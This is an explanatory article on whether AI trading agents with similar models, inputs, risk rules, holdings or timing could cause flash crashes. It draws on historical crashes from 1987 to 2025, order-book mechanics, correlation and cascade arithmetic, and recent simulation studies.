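# Can Similar AI Trading Agents Cause Flash Crashes?

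## What is a flash crash, and how can trading agents be alike?

A flash crash is a deep fall in a price within seconds or minutes, after which the price soon recovers most of the loss. The best-known case is the crash in US shares on 6 May 2010. Around midnight UK time on 7 October 2016, the pound fell about 9% against the US dollar and then quickly regained most of the loss, according to *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, an analysis by the FCA, the British financial regulator. This happened even though currency markets handled more than five trillion dollars of trades a day. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, concluded in *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) that such events were occurring in a broader range of markets than before.

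Trading agents, software that decides what to buy or sell and when, could create a new way for flash crashes to happen. If many of them react to an event in the same way, they all buy or all sell at once. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in *Agents of change* (2026) that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a market already under stress. It is still uncertain whether similar AI agents could cause a flash crash, and whether a mix of strategies would prevent one.

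### How one order moves a price

According to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010), more than half of the world's financial markets use an order book, a list of every offer to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted. A trader who can wait posts a limit order, which names a quantity and a price. Waiting offers to buy are bids, offers to sell are asks, and the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask is the spread. A trader in a hurry sends a market order instead. The exchange matches it with the best-priced waiting order, then the next best, until it has filled the whole quantity.

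The table shows the buying side of a small order book, adapted from an example by Gould and colleagues. A lot is the smallest quantity that traders can exchange.

| Bid price | Lots wanted, full book | Lots wanted, after two cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 2 | 1 |
| $1.49 | 1 | 0 |
| $1.48 | 2 | 2 |
| $1.45 | 1 | 1 |
| $1.40 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose someone sells four lots at once. In the full book, the sale uses up both bids at $1.50, the one at $1.49 and one of the two at $1.48, so the highest remaining bid is $1.48, two cents lower than before. Suppose instead that buyers had cancelled two of the nine bids just beforehand, as in the right-hand column. The same sale then takes one lot at $1.50, two at $1.48 and one at $1.45, and the highest remaining bid is $1.40. The price has fallen ten cents, or almost 7%, without any bad news or extra selling.

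Price impact is how far the price moves per unit of net buying or selling. It is half a cent per lot in the full book and two and a half cents in the depleted one. Price impact is closely linked to liquidity, which is how much traders can buy or sell without moving the price much. *Statistical theory of the continuous double auction*, which models order books mathematically, makes the link explicit: a given order moves the price less in a denser book. Cancellations also affect the price. *The price impact of order book events* (2009) treats the withdrawal of a bid as a loss of upward pressure on the price, even when nobody sells.

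Simulations often replace the book with a formula. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, used

P(t) = P(t−1) + δ × net(t) / N

where P is the price, net is purchases minus sales in that round, N is the number of agents and δ sets the price impact. A low δ stands for a deep market and a high δ for a thin one. Take δ = 2 and 100 agents who each trade one share. If 60 sell and 40 buy, net sales are 20 and the price falls by 0.4. If all 100 sell, it falls by 2. No agent has traded more than before, and the fall is five times as large because they agreed.

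### Who supplies the bids

Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, traders who stand ready both to buy and to sell and who earn the spread between the two prices. Their risks include building up an unwanted holding of the asset and trading with people who know more about its value, according to Gould and colleagues. When those risks rise, a market maker can cancel its orders or post them at worse prices. Some market makers are high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and hold positions briefly, so they can withdraw their bids very quickly. On 6 May 2010, waiting buy orders in the main US share-index future shrank from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion before the large sale that preceded the crash, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

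Value traders supply bids for a different reason. They buy an asset when its price is below what they think is its fundamental value, meaning its worth based on expected earnings, and sell when the price is above it. If a share worth $120 trades at $100, a value trader buys, which helps close the $20 gap. People in a real market disagree in their estimates of fundamental value, but in a simulation the experimenter sets it and can measure exactly how far the price has moved from it.

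Three devices can interrupt or add to this flow of orders. One is a stop-loss, an order to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. It limits the owner's loss but adds a sale to a market that is already falling.

A kill switch stops an agent from trading without selling what it holds. It ends the agent's sales, but also any purchases that might have supported the price.

In a trading pause, an exchange halts trading because a price has moved too far too fast. The pause gives buyers time to return. However, Bank Underground's *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018) suggests that a pause in sterling futures may have reduced liquidity in the currency market, because some market makers relied on futures prices as a guide.

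The small order book also shows how a stop-loss can spread a fall. Suppose another owner has set one at $1.42. In the full book, the four-lot sale doesn't push the price down that far. In the depleted book, the price drops to $1.40, which triggers the stop-loss, and its sale takes from the last three bids. A cascade is a chain in which each wave of orders moves the price and so triggers the next wave.

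### Flash crashes, bad news and bubbles

Some prices fall fast because the asset is worth less. If a drug company's main product fails its trial, the shares might fall by a third within a minute and stay down. A market that works well should produce this kind of lasting fall in response to news. Ross and colleagues simulated a similar event by cutting the fundamental value from 120 to 90 two-thirds of the way through their simulation. A price that drops to 90 and stays there has followed the news. If it dropped to 60 before climbing back to 90, the drop below 90 would look like a flash crash on top of a justified fall.

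Outside a simulation, people have to judge from the rebound whether a fall was a flash crash or a response to bad news, and the rebound comes only afterwards. During the first minute, a value trader cannot be sure whether the asset has become cheap or the news has become worse. This is one plausible reason buyers hold back when the market most needs them.

Unlike a flash crash, a bubble builds over a long period. The price climbs above fundamental value, often because buyers expect past rises to continue, and may later collapse. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) placed AI agents in an experimental asset market and found that they also projected past price moves into the future, reproducing classic results from experiments with people. This is good evidence that such agents can misprice an asset together, but weaker evidence about flash crashes, which depend on a sudden shortage of bids and can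 happen without earlier overpricing.

### Three kinds of automated trader

The simplest automated trader is a program with fixed rules, such as selling whenever the price drops 2% below its average over the past hour. Anyone with the code and the data can work out when it will sell.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning finds its strategy by trial and error. It takes an action in a market, usually a simulated one or a replay of past prices, and receives a score, such as its profit. Training then makes high-scoring actions more likely. After many repetitions, the agent has a strategy that no person wrote and that its owner may struggle to describe. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed a related type of system in the 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep*. These "deep trading agents" are built on neural networks and can output tradeable orders.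 According to FIN's summary of the speech, Hall was concerned that they could make markets brittle and highly correlated.

A language-model agent uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to make decisions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes them as working in a loop. The agent collects prices, news or charts and retrieves records of earlier trades. The model reasons about what to do, and a separate component turns its answer into an order. The outcome feeds into the next round. The time between one decision and the next is the agent's decision cycle.

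These categories overlap. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a language-model agent further, and they can add a fixed stop-loss to any agent. An agent's category alone therefore does not show how similar it is to other agents.

### Five ways of being alike

Agents share **a model** when the same trained system, or, for simple programs, the same code, makes their decisions. Suppose two funds rent the same language model. One uses it weekly to read the filings of Japanese manufacturers, and the other uses it every ten minutes to trade American bank shares based on headlines, under a strict loss limit. The funds share a model but have no obvious reason to sell at the same moment.

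Agents share **inputs** when they receive the same news, data or instructions. Experiments by Ross and colleagues separate the effect of shared inputs from that of a shared model. They simulated separate markets for three language models, and in some runs gave every agent the same commentary, which falsely claimed that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. The commentary misled all three models. In markets made up entirely of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, every order pushed the price towards fundamental value when the commentary was harmless, but only 42% did when it was misleading, although the model was the same. Traders in the same market can also hardly avoid sharing the price as an input.

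A shared **risk rule** forces agents to act at the same threshold, whatever they forecast for the asset. An agent that learned by trial and error to trade oil and a language-model agent that trades bank shares might both have to sell any position that loses 5%. They share neither a model nor an asset, and one may check its losses every second and the other daily. The rule makes them sell together only if both markets fall. In real cases, sellers that share a risk rule usually have something else in common too. Stop-loss orders contributed to the pound's fall in 2016, according to BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017), and those sellers shared a holding as well as a type of order.

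**Holdings** can link agents that make decisions in entirely different ways. Suppose a fund's fixed-rule program owns shares in a small company because an index includes them, while a language-model agent owns the same shares because of its assessment of the annual report. When a client withdraws money from the fund, the program sells shares and the price falls. The second agent's portfolio loses value, even though that agent has received no news about the company and follows no similar rule. Whether it also sells depends on the other ways the agents are alike.

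Finally, agents can share **timing**. Several might decide on the hour, even if they use different models and data to trade different portfolios under different limits. Where those portfolios overlap, some agents will buy while others sell, and most of their orders may cancel out. The danger comes when they happen to mostly buy or mostly sell, because the order book then has to absorb at once orders that it might have absorbed easily over twenty minutes.

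Removing one similarity between agents can leave others in place. For example, moving half of the agents to another company's language model doesn't change a stop-loss level that they all share. Similarity also isn't always harmful. Ross and colleagues found that when the information was accurate, a larger share of language-model agents kept the price closer to fundamental value.

### What kinds of evidence exist

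Records from real markets are the strongest evidence because they show how traders behaved with real money. Researchers can use them to sort participants by behaviour. *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides on US index futures, separates 16 high-frequency traders from much larger groups of other buyers and sellers. But these records mostly describe older, simpler programs. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, only 2% of respondents reported agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), and Breeden noted that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. With so few agents in a position to cause a crash, a lack of such crashes is weak evidence of what a larger population would do.

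Researchers often test trading agents on past prices, but these tests cannot show whether similar agents can cause flash crashes. Recorded prices don't change in response to the agents' orders, so even a thousand identical agents selling at once would not move them.

Simulated markets remove that limitation, since the agents' orders do change the price. They also let researchers test the same shock on similar agents and on varied ones. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), a collaboration that includes the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, is building such a market to compare rule-based portfolio managers with ones that run on language models. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) feeds decisions measured from language models into a simulated market to find how many agents it takes for correlated choices to cause a crash.

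A simulation's results depend on which traders the experimenter includes and how they behave. In the market of Ross and colleagues, the market maker always quotes a spread of 0.5% and never leaves. In the pound's crash, investment banks and other dealers did leave, which the FCA found amplified the fall. A simulation with a permanent market maker may therefore understate how far similar agents could push a price. It could also overstate the danger if it omits value traders who would step in to buy.

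Theoretical models are one step further removed from the market. With them, researchers can calculate, for instance, how much new selling each fall in price must trigger before a cascade sustains itself, but they can only find out whether real agents sell that much by measuring it.

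## Have similar strategies crashed markets before?

Traders using similar strategies have made several crashes worse, but investigators disagree about how much of each fall they caused. The best-documented case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which happened in a market full of fairly simple trading programs. In four other episodes between 1987 and 2025, traders followed the same selling rule, held the same assets, reacted to the same headline and were subject to the same margin rule, respectively.

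### 6 May 2010, step by step

US share prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, the fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, so selling it protects a shareholder against a fall in the market. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. These details come from a joint 2010 report by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

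Tying sales to volume is less cautious than it seems. High volume usually means that many people are willing to buy, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program aims to sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders start reselling to each other and volume reaches 60,000, the target triples to 5,400, even if no new long-term buyer has arrived.

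At first the market absorbed the sales. The buyers included high-frequency traders, investors who wanted to keep the contracts, and arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between linked markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold either the underlying shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their sales spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

The high-frequency traders soon began to sell what they had bought. The E-mini fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41 p.m. Then, in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The regulators called this "hot potato" trading.

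By 2:45:28 p.m., the waiting buy orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 p.m. it had almost returned to its level before the drop.

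Waddell & Reed's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts before the pause. The firm kept selling until 2:51 p.m., according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The price therefore began to recover while the program was still selling, which suggests that the return of buyers mattered more than an end to the sales.

It is less clear why the buyers came back. The regulators credited the pause. In a 2016 paper also called *The Flash Crash*, Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin offered another explanation, which they described as preliminary. Reports of SPY trades arrived later and later as the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label the trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Aldrich and his co-authors suggested that traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust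 their data and returned once they knew which prices were old.

Many individual shares fell much further than the index. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in about three minutes, then were back at $39.51 a minute later. Stop-loss orders from small investors added to the selling in some of these securities.

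### What the trading records show

The published version of *The Flash Crash* (Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses confidential audit-trail data to see who was buying and selling. The data cover every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010 and identify the accounts on both sides, more than 15,000 accounts in all. They omit orders that never led to a trade, so they cannot show who cancelled bids.

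The researchers sorted accounts by behaviour. Intermediaries bought and sold throughout the day but kept their net holdings small. Over the three days before the crash, their end-of-day position averaged no more than 5% of their trading volume. The researchers labelled the 16 busiest intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest market makers, although none had a duty to keep quoting prices. Fundamental buyers and sellers ended a day with a net purchase or sale of at least 15% of their volume. Small traders handled fewer than ten contracts, and the researchers called everyone else opportunistic traders.

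| Class of trader | Accounts on 6 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market makers | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small traders | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Total volume more than doubled on 6 May, so the high-frequency traders handled more contracts than usual even though their share fell. But their combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers' never exceeded 1,500. During the fall, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. The intermediaries could not have absorbed that difference without holding far more than they did on an ordinary day. Opportunistic traders bought most of those contracts,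 probably while selling shares elsewhere.

Kirilenko and colleagues compared each group's purchases and sales with price changes, second by second. Outside the crash, when the price fell by one tick (the smallest possible step), high-frequency traders sold about 31 contracts in the same second. During the crash they sold about 33, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Market makers normally bought about 15 contracts for each one-tick fall, but during the crash they bought only about one.

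In earlier slides, also titled *The Flash Crash*, the researchers said that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. They later published the narrower finding that these traders did not change their behaviour as prices fell. Their usual behaviour could still have deepened the fall. On 6 May, high-frequency traders accounted for about 26% of all sales made by accepting the best bid, but 39% of the last 100 contracts sold before that bid ran out and the price dropped.

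This matters for similar AI agents because the 16 firms did not need to panic or switch strategies to stop being useful as buyers. They all avoided large holdings, so they ran out of room to buy at about the same time. However, the study pools their accounts, so it cannot show how alike the individual programs were. Their combined holdings changed little during the heavy hot-potato trading, so some firms must have been buying while others sold. The firms were alike in how much they would hold, but perhaps much less alike in whether they were buying or selling at a given moment.

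### A large order, disconnected markets or a manipulator?

The regulators blamed the crash mainly on one large sell order in a nervous market with few buyers. CME Group, which owns the exchange, had testified days after the crash that its markets functioned properly (CME Group, 2010). It later disputed the regulators' explanation, pointing out that the order's 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of volume while the program was running. But share of volume is a poor measure of the strain on a market when much of that volume comes from traders reselling what they have just bought. The order was more than twelve times the largest combined position that the intermediaries took.

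If the regulators were right, a single seller was enough to start the crash, and similarity mattered among the traders who might have bought and held the contracts. Aldrich and his co-authors reached a related conclusion with a simulation in which large sell orders could cause a flash crash without any news. In their model, the risk of another crash depended on the ratio of fast traders who use up waiting orders to slower traders who act on fundamental value. Adding more varieties of fast trader might therefore do little to reduce that risk if the slower buyers were still missing.

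Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen offered a different explanation in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. They argued that arbitrage between trading venues broke down before prices collapsed, so a seller in one venue had to rely only on that venue's buyers. At the widest point, someone could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY, a gap that arbitrageurs would normally close almost at once. Yueshen estimated in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that this breakdown cost the large seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

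Menkveld and Yueshen called their evidence "suggestive". CFA Institute's *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* provides some independent support, reporting that measures of how widely trading was scattered across venues helped explain the extreme price moves. On this account, the missing connection between markets caused the damage, which could have happened even if the traders in each venue were very different from one another. Similarity would matter only if the arbitrageurs had all stopped for the same reason, such as a shared limit on price differences or a shared distrust of the data.

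The third explanation involves spoofing by Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. His program gave a false impression of supply by posting sell orders he intended to cancel. On 6 May it ran continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. New York time. For about the last two hours, its orders were worth $170 million to just over $200 million and made up 20–29% of all waiting sell orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016). Sarao cancelled them about a minute before the steepest part of the fall, though other spoof orders entered by hand continued until 2:45. The court found that these actions contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book. The CFTC (2016) announced that Sarao had pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in a related criminal case and agreed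 to more than $38 million in penalties and repayments in the civil one.

Spoofing works only if other traders respond to the fake orders. If Sarao did help cause the crash, it would be a case of shared inputs, with many programs making the same wrong inference from the same order book. Aldrich and his co-authors thought it "highly unlikely" that the spoofing caused the crash. Using the full order book, they found little or no link between later price moves and imbalances far from the current price, where Sarao's orders sat. However, they could not rule out that some programs were monitoring imbalances that deep in the book. Sarao admitted manipulating prices that day, but his admission doesn't establish whether the crash would have happened anyway.

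Each of these explanations could be partly true. For example, a false signal could have discouraged some buyers before a large order arrived in a poorly connected market. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart*, a statement on the official report, that "there was no one culprit". The records give good evidence that similar limits on holdings left the market short of buyers, but much weaker evidence that similar selling decisions started the fall.

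### October 1987: one selling rule

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage loss. Many investigators blamed portfolio insurance, a strategy that large funds used to limit their losses by selling as the market fell.

As a simplified example, suppose a fund worth $100 million wants to stay above $90 million. Its rule is to hold shares worth five times the gap between its value and that floor, so it starts with $50 million in shares and $50 million in cash. If share prices fall 10%, the fund is worth $95 million and the gap has halved to $5 million. The rule now allows only $25 million in shares, so the fund sells $20 million of the $45 million it still holds.

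This is a sensible precaution for one fund. But funds with tens of billions of dollars in shares were following rules like this, and their sales could push prices down and trigger more sales. Whether such a cascade grows or dies out depends on its loop gain, which is how much further prices fall when a one-unit fall triggers selling.

The Brady Commission, a presidential task force that investigated the 1987 crash, reported in 1988 that portfolio insurers should have sold at least $12 billion under their formulas by the end of the week before the crash, but had sold less than $4 billion. This left a large backlog for Monday. That day, they sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, more than 40% of futures volume excluding trades by the exchange's own floor traders. Three insurers made $2.8 billion of those sales.

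The rule also affected traders who did not use it. According to the commission, some aggressive institutions expected the insurers to sell and tried to sell before them. A predictable group of sellers can therefore prompt others to sell, adding to the total volume of selling.

The economist Richard Roll raised the main objection to blaming portfolio insurance in *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988). Of 23 national stock markets, 19 fell by more than 20% that month, including many where portfolio insurance was rare. A US selling rule cannot easily explain why so many markets fell so far, although losses may have spread between countries. The insurers' records do show that a common rule produced heavy selling in New York and Chicago, but how much of the 22.6% fall it explains is still disputed. Unlike a flash crash, the fall took a full day, and US share prices took about two years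 to regain their 1987 peak.

### August 2007: overlapping holdings

In the week of 6 August 2007, several quantitative hedge funds, which choose shares with statistical models, suffered some of their worst losses. A fund run by Goldman Sachs lost about 30% and received $3 billion in new money. But the S&P 500 rose on 7 and 8 August, so the losses were barely visible in the index.

The funds tried to profit from differences between shares, whichever way the whole market moved. They bought shares that their models rated cheap and "shorted" those rated expensive, which means they borrowed and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. A fund that closes such a portfolio quickly has to sell the cheap shares and buy back the expensive ones, and both steps move prices against any other fund with the same positions. The purchases and sales roughly cancel out across the market, so the index barely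 moves.

Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed the week in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). They could not see the funds' portfolios, so they used historical prices to simulate a simple strategy of buying shares that had recently done badly and shorting those that had done well. Without borrowed money, the strategy lost about 6.9% from 7 to 9 August, then gained 5.9% on 10 August. Real funds often borrowed several times their capital, which multiplied the losses and forced some to sell before the rebound.

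Khandani and Lo proposed that one or more large funds had quickly closed their positions, possibly to raise cash after losses in other markets. This caused losses at funds with similar holdings, which then cut their own positions. The sharp reversal on the fourth day fits that explanation, because price moves caused by news that permanently changed the shares' value should not have reversed so quickly. But the explanation is an inference from prices, and nobody has publicly identified the first seller. If it is right, a fund might not have known how much its holdings overlapped with its rivals' until those rivals began to sell.

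### April 2013: one headline

At 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Dow fell by about 145 points, or 1%, within roughly two minutes, and the companies in the S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in market value. Prices recovered within minutes as the AP and the White House denied the report.

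If the report had been true, selling would have been reasonable, so traders with different models, holdings and risk limits could all have sold. More varied strategies would have helped only if some traders had checked the claim or been willing to buy before anyone could check it.

People disagreed about who drove the fall. Some commentators blamed programs that scan news and social media for words such as "explosion". Human traders also saw the message, and other programs could have sold simply because the price was dropping. Market makers may also have cancelled their bids, which would have let fairly few sales move the price a long way. Prices alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The timing strongly suggests that the false headline triggered the fall, but it doesn't show how many traders acted on the headline itself.

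### 10 October 2025: one margin rule

Crypto markets had their largest recorded wave of forced selling on 10 October 2025, after President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell roughly 14%, from about $122,000 earlier that day to below $105,000, and the steepest part of the fall lasted less than an hour. Some smaller coins briefly lost more than half their value. CoinGlass, a data company, counted over $19 billion of forcibly closed positions within 24 hours, held by about 1.6 million traders. That figure is the total size of the positions, and the traders' own losses were smaller.

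Many of these traders had borrowed heavily. Someone with $1,000 can open a $10,000 position in bitcoin futures, and a 10% fall wipes out the $1,000. Under its margin rule, the exchange protects itself by closing the position shortly before that point. If a person trading by instinct and a sophisticated program borrowed in the same proportion and bought at the same price, the exchange will sell their positions at almost the same moment. These forced sales can start a cascade.

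Exchanges also had a rule called auto-deleveraging, under which they closed profitable positions on the other side of the market to cover losses when they could not find enough buyers. Some traders had bet against one coin to offset the risk of owning another. When an exchange closed the profitable bet, those traders were exposed to further falls and had a reason to sell the coin they still owned.

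The tariff announcement was real news, so part of the fall may have been justified, but people dispute what made it so deep. Critics pointed to Binance, the largest crypto exchange, where many traders had used a token called USDe as collateral for their borrowing. USDe normally trades close to one dollar, but it fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying much nearer to a dollar elsewhere. Because Binance valued the collateral using prices on its own order book, traders could lose their positions over a price that existed on only one exchange.

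Binance paid about $283 million in compensation but denied that the USDe token had started the crash. According to its timeline, the wider market reached its low shortly before USDe's sharpest fall. If that is correct, Binance's method of valuing the token caused additional losses for its customers but cannot explain most of the initial drop. The tariff news, heavy borrowing and a shortage of buyers would then be more likely causes.

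## How does likeness amplify a shock, and when does variety damp it?

In 1987 and in October 2025, traders who followed the same rule sold together, and their sales set off more selling. In such cases, how far the price falls depends on the size of the first wave of orders and how much more selling each fall triggers. Likeness among traders can increase either one without changing the other.

### The size of the first wave

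Suppose N traders each place one order a minute, with purchases counted as positive and sales as negative. Over many minutes, each trader's orders average zero and have a standard deviation of s shares, a measure of their typical size. For simplicity, every pair of traders has the same correlation r between their orders, which is 0 if the orders are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, measures how widely the combined order swings. Each trader contributes s² to it, plus r·s² for each of the N−1 other traders:

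variance of the total = N·s² + N(N−1)·r·s²

Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average order:

variance of the average = (1−r)·s²/N + r·s²

The term with N in it shrinks as more traders join, because their unrelated choices cancel out. The term r·s² stays the same however many traders join, so Ross and colleagues call it a floor on risk.

If 400 traders act independently and each one's orders have a standard deviation of 100 shares a minute, their total has a standard deviation of 2,000 shares. If the correlation between any two traders' orders, r, is 0.5, the figure rises to about 28,300, although the individual orders are no larger than before. If the totals follow a bell curve, the correlated traders will sell a net 20,000 shares or more in about one minute out of four. Independent traders would in practice never sell that much, because it would be a ten-standard-deviation event.

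The effective number of independent traders expresses the same result as a head count. The average order of n unrelated traders has a variance of s²/n. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for n gives

effective number = N / (1 + (N−1)·r)

At r = 0.5, the 400 traders move the market about as much as two unrelated traders would if each placed orders for 200 people.

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of total orders (shares) | Effective number of traders |
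|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 4,500 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 12,800 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 28,300 | 2 |
| 1 | 40,000 | 1 |

In a large group of traders, even a low correlation removes most of the independence. Two traders with a correlation of 0.01 would look unrelated to anyone who compared their records, yet 400 such traders count as only 80 independent ones. As the group grows, this effective number approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between any two traders, so a million traders with a correlation of 0.1 count as ten.

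*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) made this calculation for AI agents that manage people's savings. It assumed that one company's model served about 80% of clients, as in the consumer chatbot market of September 2026, and that different companies' models shared about half of the variation in their views. It also allowed for clients' personal circumstances. On these assumptions, the agents' views were equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients they had. The result depends on assumed similarities, and nobody has measured it in the agents' actual trades.

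Agreement among traders can also help correct a wrong price. Ross and colleagues therefore subtract each trader's response to the gap between price and value from its order, and apply the variance formula only to the remainder.

### From a first fall to a cascade

Now suppose the first wave has pushed the price down by an amount d. Let k be the loop gain, the further fall that each one-unit fall triggers. The first fall then leads to a second one of k·d, which leads to a third of k²·d, and so on. The total fall T consists of the first move plus everything that selling in response adds, which is k·T. So T = d + k·T, and

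total fall = d / (1 − k)

With k = 0.8, a 2% fall is followed by falls of 1.6%, 1.28% and 1.02%, and the series adds up to 10%. With k = 0.5, the total is only 4%. When k is 1 or more, each fall is at least as large as the one before and the sum has no limit. A real cascade would still end eventually, because sellers run out of things to sell, the exchange pauses trading or buyers arrive.

The loop gain is the amount that traders sell for each 1% fall, multiplied by the price impact per dollar sold. The insured fund in the 1987 example sold $20 million of shares after a 10% fall, or $2 million for each 1%. Suppose selling $2 million lowers the price by 0.2%. One fund then produces a loop gain of 0.2, and each additional fund like it adds another 0.2.

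| Funds following the rule | Loop gain | Total fall after a 2% shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 10% |
| 5 | 1.0 | No limit |

The fifth fund is no more reckless than the others, and on its own it would add only half a percentage point to a 2% fall. (The table keeps each fund's response constant. A real insured fund would sell less per 1% as its shareholding shrank.)

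### Variety helps when some traders buy

In the market with four insured funds, a 2% fall becomes 10%. If value traders who buy $2 million of shares for each 1% fall replace two of the funds, purchases match sales, k is zero and the fall stops at 2%. With three value traders and one insured fund, k is −0.4, and the price ends 1.4% down because the buyers reverse part of the shock.

Suppose instead that the two replacements are a trend-following program, which sells because the price is dropping, and a language-model agent, which takes the drop as a sign of bad news. The four traders now use three different methods. But if the replacements also sell $2 million for each 1% fall, k is still 0.8 and the price still drops 10%, because the formula includes only the traders' net response to the price. Different reasons for selling therefore don't damp the cascade. Variety damps it when traders'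 responses oppose each other. Replacing two sellers with traders who do nothing would also help somewhat, since k would drop to 0.4.

*Is an investor stolen their profits by mimic investors?* (Mizuta and Yagi, 2026) shows in a simulation that adding identical traders can make prices more or less stable, depending on the traders' strategy. The simulation added 99 identical traders, each of whom could own or short at most one share, to an order-book market of 1,000 varied traders. Prices became steadier when the 99 were value traders. Prices became very unstable when the 99 were trend followers, who bought if the price was higher than at a set time in the past and sold if it was lower.

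When Mizuta and Yagi added more value traders, their average profit fell because their trades closed the price gaps they profited from. Adding more trend followers raised that group's average profit because their orders strengthened the trends they followed. If real markets worked this way, competition would reduce the number of traders using the stabilising value strategy and attract more to destabilising trend following.

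Buyers also have limits, so a mix of strategies that looks balanced on a quiet day can become one-sided partway through a crash. In the example with two insured funds and two value traders, each value trader spends $4 million during the first 2% fall. If that is all the money they have, k rises from zero to 0.4, and another 2% shock becomes a 3.3% fall. Something similar happened on 6 May 2010, when the fast intermediaries had little room to add to their holdings.

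### Thinner liquidity and shared timing

Loop gain also rises if bids disappear. With two insured funds and no value traders, k is 0.4 and a 2% shock grows to 3.3%. If no new sellers arrive but market makers withdraw enough bids to double price impact, k doubles to 0.8 and the same shock grows to 10%.

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which the spread of AI trading could thin out the bids. The model's AI traders act on partly shared signals, and its market makers protect themselves against better-informed traders by moving the price further for each order. Price impact grows with the AI traders' market share, so a coefficient much like k rises faster than that share. If price impact were fixed, the coefficient would rise only in proportion. The model's feedback comes from AI predictions that affect the values they forecast, so the result applies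 to ordinary selling cascades only by analogy.

Market makers may also be slow to return. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a threshold at which market making collapses. It also derives a range of conditions in which existing market making continues but does not restart once it has stopped.

These formulas may well exaggerate the danger. They assume that every extra share sold moves the price by the same amount. In Kohli's main simulation, selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far, as researchers have often found with large real orders. Each wave of selling then weakens the next, and no cascade ran out of control even when agents held 15% of the market. When Kohli instead made price impact constant and had every agent follow an automatic risk rule, the estimated loop gain still reached only 0.06 with agents holding 20% of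 the market.

These results are reassuring about sell-offs that last for days, but they are weaker evidence about flash crashes because Kohli's simulation advances one day at a time, which gives new bids time to arrive. When orders come in a rush, each sale can lower the price more than the one before. In the depleted order book described earlier, the first lot sold lowered the best bid by two cents and the fourth by five. In Kohli's model, the loop gain also rises with volatility, so a figure from an average day would understate it in a crisis.

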